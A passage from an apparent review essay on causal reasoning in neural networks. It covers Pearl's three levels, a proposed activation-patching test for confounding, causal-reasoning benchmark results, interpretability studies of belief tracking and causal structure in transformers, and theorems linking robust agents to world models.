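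For patients who did not take the drug, the association is P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.26, and the intervention P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) is again 0.50. A patient who took the drug and recovered would also have recovered without it, with probability 1, because the drug does nothing and everything else about the patient stays the same. The three levels give 0.26, 0.50 and 1 for questions that sound nearly the same.

To answer a question at the second level, a reasoner has to know which variable causes which, as well as the probabilities. If Z recorded whether a fever had fallen, and the drug lowered fevers, the same table of probabilities could describe a drug that works, and P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) would be 0.74. Pearl expresses this causal knowledge as a structural causal model, which resembles the causal model of the bracket problem but has a random term in each rule. To calculate the effect of do(X=1), a reasoner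 sets X to 1 in the model, as a researcher set the bracket sum to 13.

The same scheme applies to changes researchers make to a network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines a counterfactual about a network as the output the network would have produced on an observed input if someone had changed one component and held everything else fixed.

### An internal test for confounding

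The drug example suggests a test in which the researcher intervenes on a network while it answers a question about an intervention. A researcher gives a network the probabilities and asks for the recovery rate if everyone took the drug. The researcher then finds the activation that encodes P(Z=1), the share of young patients, and changes its value from 0.5 to 0.8. With a linear probe w, the smallest change to the activation that moves the probe's reading by 0.3 is

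Δh = 0.3 w / ‖w‖²

A network that adjusts for Z should now output 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A network that relies on association would first calculate the share of young patients among those who take the drug, which is now 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94, and should then output about 0.85. No published study appears to have run this proposed test.

The numbers need some care. Before the change, a network that answers by association says 0.74, which is also what an adjusting network says afterwards. If the researcher looked only at the second answer, a patch that did nothing to the wrong kind of network would look like a success. Changing the share to 0.3 avoids this:

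| How the network answers the intervention question | Original share, 0.5 | Share changed to 0.8 | Share changed to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts for age | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| By association | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

The network might also store the share of old patients separately. If the patch raised the share of young patients to 0.8 but left the share of old patients at 0.5, a network that adjusts for age would calculate 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.77, so an answer near 0.77 would suggest that the patch was incomplete.

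A bigger weakness is that the drug has no effect, so a network that ignored it and reported the overall recovery rate would give the same answers as one that adjusts for age. To separate them, suppose the probability of recovery is 0.1, plus 0.2 for taking the drug, plus 0.6 for being young. Reducing the share of young patients from 0.5 to 0.3 then gives six different values: the adjusted answer falls from 0.60 to 0.48, the answer by association from 0.78 to 0.68, and the overall recovery rate from 0.50 to 0.36.

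Another version would keep the same probabilities but change the causal structure. One prompt would say that age influences who takes the drug, and the other would say that the drug influences Z. Copying the activations that encode the causal direction from one prompt to the other should change the answer to the original problem from 0.50 to 0.74. This would test the part of the problem that the statistics don't determine.

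The closest existing method comes from *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), which edits probabilities inside a network trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model. Such a model moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, so a good predictor must track how likely each state is. The paper uses a probe to shift these probabilities and compares the network's next-token predictions with those that the new probabilities imply, over a grid of 496 targets. It warns that probes trained without a penalty on large weights tend to favour features that don't behave as expected when edited. The direction that best reads P(Z=1) may therefore be the wrong one to change. The paper uses distributed alignment search as its reference for directions that do affect the output, and the confounding test should probably do the same.

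### Causal parrots and benchmark scores

Most of the evidence about causal reasoning in language models still comes from their answers. In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Zečević and colleagues argued that a model can talk about causes without reasoning about them. Its training text states many causal facts, such as that altitude affects temperature. A model that learns which of these statements go together can repeat them correctly but may be unable to work out an effect that nobody has described.

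CLadder, a benchmark that Jin and colleagues published the same year, is meant to test for this. It has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions across Pearl's three levels, and a program calculates each answer from a structural causal model. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) reports that GPT-4 originally scored 62% and the first LLaMA model 44%, where guessing would give about 50%.

Models that write out their reasoning do far better. On a sample of 100 CLadder questions in *CRAwDAD* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.0%, OpenAI's o1 89.0% and o3-mini 92.2%. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5% with a medium amount of reasoning. The same paper examines the code that generates CLadder and finds three levels at which the benchmark's design helps determine the answer in advance, each giving models a possible shortcut. It also tests models on questions with information needed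 for the calculation removed. This is a useful control because a model that still answers them correctly must be relying on something else.

Yu and Zhou tested whether models use the meaning of words as a shortcut. They replaced variable names such as "smoking" and "cancer" with X₁ and X₂ and left the causal structure, the numbers and the correct answer unchanged. Five open models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters had to answer yes or no immediately. Their average accuracy on intervention questions fell from 61.8% to 54.2%. It fell 21 points for stories about vaccines and 12 for stories about smoking, subjects a model has likely read a lot about. Renaming made almost no difference on CLadder questions that already used invented words. Nine larger open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, lost 6.7 points on average.

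Yu and Zhou also report that accuracy on association questions didn't fall, and take this as a sign that the new names didn't simply make the text harder to read. But the five models scored only 50.8% on those questions before the names were changed, so their accuracy could hardly have fallen. On two other benchmarks, where the drops were often larger, Yu and Zhou replaced every noun. Those questions depend on common sense, and a person would also struggle to say what follows from an event without knowing what the objects are. The CLadder result is the most convincing of the three. It shows that familiar words help models that answer immediately, but not how much they help a model that reasons in writing.

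Accuracy still declines from level to level in newer models. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, wrote three five-option questions about each of 4,145 passages, so that differences between passages could not explain differences in accuracy between levels. The questions at their lowest level ask for a cause or effect stated in the text, which is not quite what Pearl means by association.

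| Model | Cause stated in the text | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |

Some of the decline may come from the answer key. The answers for the lowest level come from existing annotations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers for the other two levels and people then checked them. Questions about what would have happened also leave more room for disagreement than questions about what did happen.

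The strongest models' success may also depend on tools. *CausalDS* (2026) tests agents on data-science problems. GPT-6 Astra ranked first in one comparison and fourth in another, behind GLM 5.3, Claude Fable and DeepSeek. An agent that knows which statistical method to run shows some causal knowledge, but the software may do the adjustment.

### A causal model overwritten inside a network

Few studies have looked for causal inference in a network's activations, and the clearest result comes from a small transformer trained on an artificial language. In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) generated the transformer's training text from structural causal models with four variables. Each variable is a constant plus a weighted sum of earlier variables and a little noise. The ten constants and weights can each be −1, 0 or 1, which gives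 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible models, each with a four-letter name.

The network was trained on two kinds of text. The first kind gave a causal model's name and some noisy measurements, often taken after an intervention on one or two variables. The second gave the name, some observations and interventions, and the correct counterfactual prediction for each variable. For 1,000 of the causal models, the training text included only the first kind.

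The network could still answer counterfactual questions about those 1,000 models. Its predictions were off by 0.016 on average, compared with 2.237 for always giving the average answer. It can't have memorised these answers. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that it discovered each model's causal structure from the measurements and combined it with a method of inference learned from the other models.

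They then trained linear probes to read each weight from the residual stream at the last letter of the name. From about layer 5 of 12, the probes could read many of the weights better than chance. To test whether the network used what the probes read, they changed the activations until the probe's output for one weight switched from 0 to 1, which should add an arrow from the first variable to the second. In the example they show, the network's predictions then matched the answers calculated from a causal model with that arrow.

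This goes further than editing a piece on Othello-GPT's board, because the researchers changed a rule about how variables affect one another rather than the value of one variable. It is close to the proposed test for confounding, except that they edited an arrow instead of a probability. The evidence is weaker than it first appears, because they made the edit at layer 3, where the probe for that weight was right 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They also found the new activation by gradient descent, which can produce states that the network never reaches by itself. A stronger report would give the share of edits that produced the calculated answer across many weights and questions.

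*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) tries to read causal structure more directly by treating the attention between tokens as a linear causal model and using tests of statistical independence to infer which tokens influence which. The inferred graph depends on assumptions that link independence to missing arrows in the graph. As with any structure read from a network, a patching experiment is needed to show that the network uses it.

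### Counterfactuals without a hidden cause

In Pearl's method, a reasoner answers a counterfactual question by inferring the unobserved circumstances of the actual case, changing X, and predicting the outcome with those circumstances held fixed. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Miller, Schölkopf and Guo, 2025) reduced this to a problem with one unobserved number. The rule is y = βx + u, where β is the same for every example in a prompt and u differs between examples. Suppose β is 2 and one example has x = 3 and y = 7. Then u is 1, and if x had been 5, y would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11.

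Networks were trained on prompts that listed examples, marked one of them and gave a new value of x. A 12-layer transformer learned to predict the counterfactual y with close to the smallest possible error. Older kinds of network and transformers with only attention layers also learned the task, but a transformer with only feed-forward layers did no better than always guessing the average. Networks with eight attention heads did better when the heads were spread over more layers, which suggests that the task takes more than one step.

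But the transformer may never calculate u. The formula y + β(x′ − x), where x′ is the new value, gives 7 + 2 × (5 − 3) = 11 directly. Miller and colleagues prove that for a broad class of rules, a counterfactual answer is only a transformation of values already in the prompt. A later version of *Counterfactual Reasoning* reports that certain attention heads, which the researchers call "noise abduction heads", are central to the task, and that the residual stream linearly represents the hidden concept the examples share. To show that the network uses u as an intermediate value, a researcher could patch in these heads' activations from another example with a different u. If u changed from 1 to 4 and nothing else did, the answer should change from 11 to 14.

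### A direction the model encodes but doesn't report

In ordinary language models, the main difficulty is that the evidence stated in a question competes with what the model learned in training. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested eight open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 80 CLadder questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer. When the models had to say yes or no, they answered between 35% and 53% of the questions correctly. A linear probe on the models' activations, trained only on questions that agree with common sense, recovered the correct answer at least 96.9% of the time.

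Ding and Zhang therefore think that the models correctly encode which way the causation runs but fail to express it. The output does seem to depend on something their probes found. When they removed one direction from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, the difference between its responses to a question and its reversal, such as whether A causes B and whether B causes A, shrank by 96%. Removing a direction found in the same way from nonsense questions reduced the difference by 32%, and removing a random direction had no effect. But moving the activations along the first direction did not change the model's yes-or-no answers.

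Replacing the entire activation at the last token did change the model's answers. When the replacement came from a matching commonsense question, it corrected 57% of the 42 answers the model had got wrong. But the patch was made at layer 27 in a model with 28 layers, so it probably copied an almost finished answer. The successful removal was at the same layer, where a direction may have more to do with choosing the next word than with working out a cause.

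Ding and Zhang found a gap between what a probe can read inside the models and the models' answers, and anyone who relies on yes-or-no scores should take it seriously. But the gap isn't evidence that the models can adjust for a confounder. If a prompt states that smoking prevents cancer, a model can encode that direction by reading the sentence. To solve the drug problem, it has to use the direction to choose the right calculation.

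### How a model keeps track of beliefs

The most complete test of this type in a large language model concerns characters' beliefs. A character's beliefs are caused only by events the character took part in or saw, so a model needs a record of who knows what, separate from its record of what is true. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains how Llama 3 70B stores such a record and tests the explanation with interchange interventions.

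In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains, because Bob did not see Carla fill it. The model answered correctly about 95.7% of the time, and the researchers analysed only the questions it got right.

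They hypothesize that the model does two lookups, which they call lookbacks. While reading the story, the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup together with the mark for coffee, "second drink". At the end of the question, it holds copies of the marks for Carla and the cup. Attention matches these with the copies stored at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink". The model then uses that mark to look back again and retrieve the word "coffee". This arrangement is useful because the model reads the story before the question.

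To check the last step, the researchers patched in activations from another story, in which "tea" was both the first drink and the answer. If the patched activation holds the word itself, the model should answer "tea". If it holds only a reference to the first drink, the model should answer "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but not the answer to either story's question. Patches between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer" nearly every time, and patches after layer 56 produced "tea". The model therefore keeps a reference to the answer for many layers before it retrieves the word. The reference needed only 20 of the activation's 8,192 dimensions, and the word needed 33. As in the best arithmetic swaps, each possibility would produce a different answer, and a damaged activation would be very unlikely to produce "beer" so consistently.

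The researchers also added sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". The model then creates another mark for who can see whom and uses it in a third lookback, which adds what Carla knows to what Bob knows. This extra lookback is the best evidence that the model is tracking knowledge, because much of the rest of the mechanism could work for any question about which person goes with which object.

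Parts of the account also held for Llama 3.1 405B and for a separate collection of stories. But the main stories follow one template with two characters, and marks for "first" and "second" may not be enough for a story in which people learn from one another and change their minds. The study also includes no questions about what would happen if someone intervened, so it supports the claim that the model tracks a situation, but not that it reasons at Pearl's second level.

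### What capable agents must know

Two theorems show that some kinds of success require a model of the world. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Richens and Everitt consider an agent that has to make good decisions when interventions, or random mixtures of interventions, change the variables in its environment. If the agent makes the best decision after every such change, its decisions are enough to work out the causal model of all the variables that influence its reward. If its decisions are slightly worse than the best, they are enough to work out an approximate model.

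The drug example shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose an agent must bet on whether a patient will recover, and the recovery rate under do(X=1) is 0.34. An experimenter gives patients the drug with probability q and otherwise makes sure that they recover. The chance of recovery is then

0.34q + (1 − q)

which is above one half until q reaches about 0.76. A perfect agent therefore switches its bet at that point, and an observer who sees the switch can solve for 0.34. With enough mixtures of this kind, the observer can recover the probabilities and the arrows between variables.

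The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its reward, just as a forecaster's prediction doesn't affect the weather. It also assumes that no single decision is best in every environment, since an agent that could always make the same decision wouldn't need to learn anything. The result holds for almost all such problems, except special cases in which effects cancel exactly.

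Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt dropped the restriction on the agent's influence in *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025). Their agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to it, where fixed probabilities govern what each action does and every state is reachable from every other. It can pursue goals made of up to n steps in sequence, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can estimate it from the agent's choices with an error of at most

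√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The observer offers the agent a choice between two goals, such as making a transition happen at most k times in a series of attempts or making it happen more than k times. The value of k at which the agent changes its preference gives an estimate of the transition's probability, P. For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075. No useful bound exists for agents that pursue only immediate goals, so such an agent can perform perfectly without a model of what its actions do.

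Neither theorem shows where a network stores this knowledge. Both recover the model from the agent's behavior across many environments or goals, without examining the agent's internals. A huge table listing the best action for every goal would satisfy the theorems' conditions, but it might contain no entry for P that a researcher could change. A network could likewise spread the information over weights used for different tasks, in a form that no probe or rotation isolates. No one has shown that a particular language model meets the conditions, either. The language model would have to succeed under a very wide range of changes, and the situations people describe to it are rarely fully visible or limited to a small list of states.

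The theorems give researchers a reason to look for causal models in systems that keep performing well as their environments change. They are also consistent with the orbit network's failure to learn Newton's law, since its original task never required it to respond to a change in mass or gravity.

A network may also hold causal knowledge in a form other than Pearl's causal diagrams. *Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) argues that Pearl's framework does little to explain how language models learn causal structure. Pietsch proposes that they compare enormous numbers of contexts to find which words make a difference to what follows, much as an experimenter varies one circumstance at a time. If this is right, a search for a causal diagram inside the network could miss this knowledge, and Pietsch would need to say what a patch should change instead.

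### Learning causal strategies from passive data

Pearl argues that networks trained to predict passively collected data cannot get beyond association, because such data generally don't determine the answers at the higher levels. Butkus and Kriegeskorte reply that passively collected data can still describe interventions. A child who reads that Alice ate a cake and grew taller has passively received the result of an experiment. Text contains many such reports, as well as people's reasoning about them.

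In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to imitate recordings of an expert that first experimented to find which variables mattered and then used the result to reach a goal. The agents took no actions of their own during training. When they were later free to act, they experimented too, and they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in the recordings. This is possible because the strategy of trying each variable and keeping the one that works is the same whichever variable works.

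In a more complex environment, the agents needed explanations in words during training. With explanations, they could generalise correctly even when two possible causes had always occurred together in the recordings. Language models also learned an experimental strategy from a few examples in a prompt, provided the examples included explanations and reasoning.

These results show that an agent can learn how to investigate causes without acting during training. But they rely on the agent acting afterwards to collect its own interventional data. A model that answers one question from a fixed set of data has to use the evidence it is given, and *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) shows how this can go wrong.

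Xun trained small transformers to predict how setting X would affect Y in artificial worlds. In the 50 test worlds, raising X raised Y, but a hidden common cause made the two negatively correlated. The prompts contained passive observations, the results of interventions on X, or both. Each network was tested on the same kind of prompt it was trained on.

| Evidence in the prompt | Right direction | No clear effect | Wrong direction |
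|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Both | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

A model can't infer the causal direction from observations alone when the common cause is hidden, so the 29 errors are not failures of reasoning. The 19 errors in the middle row are failures of reasoning, because those prompts included the experiments needed to correct the false impression. Deleting the observations from the prompts restored most of the right answers without further training. The network had evidently learned to use interventions but gave more weight to correlations when both were present.

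Xun located part of this effect with activation patching, replacing the activations at the observation positions with those from a run in which every observation was zero. At layers 2 and 3 of 8, this brought the predicted effect back to about the level seen with zeroed observations. But patching that early is almost the same as deleting the observations, so the result mainly shows that the necessary information had not yet reached the other positions. Xun could not trace the effect to a small number of attention heads.

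The 41 correct answers in the last row also need a qualification. Every drug in the test helps, so the test cannot distinguish a network that has worked out the effect from one that always expects drugs to help. Every effect in the training worlds was positive too, and when Xun tested the networks on causal models from CLadder, they predicted a positive effect for 96.3% of the models where the true effect was negative. A network retrained on equal numbers of positive and negative effects learned to read the direction from interventions in worlds like those it had trained on, but it still favored positive answers on CLadder.
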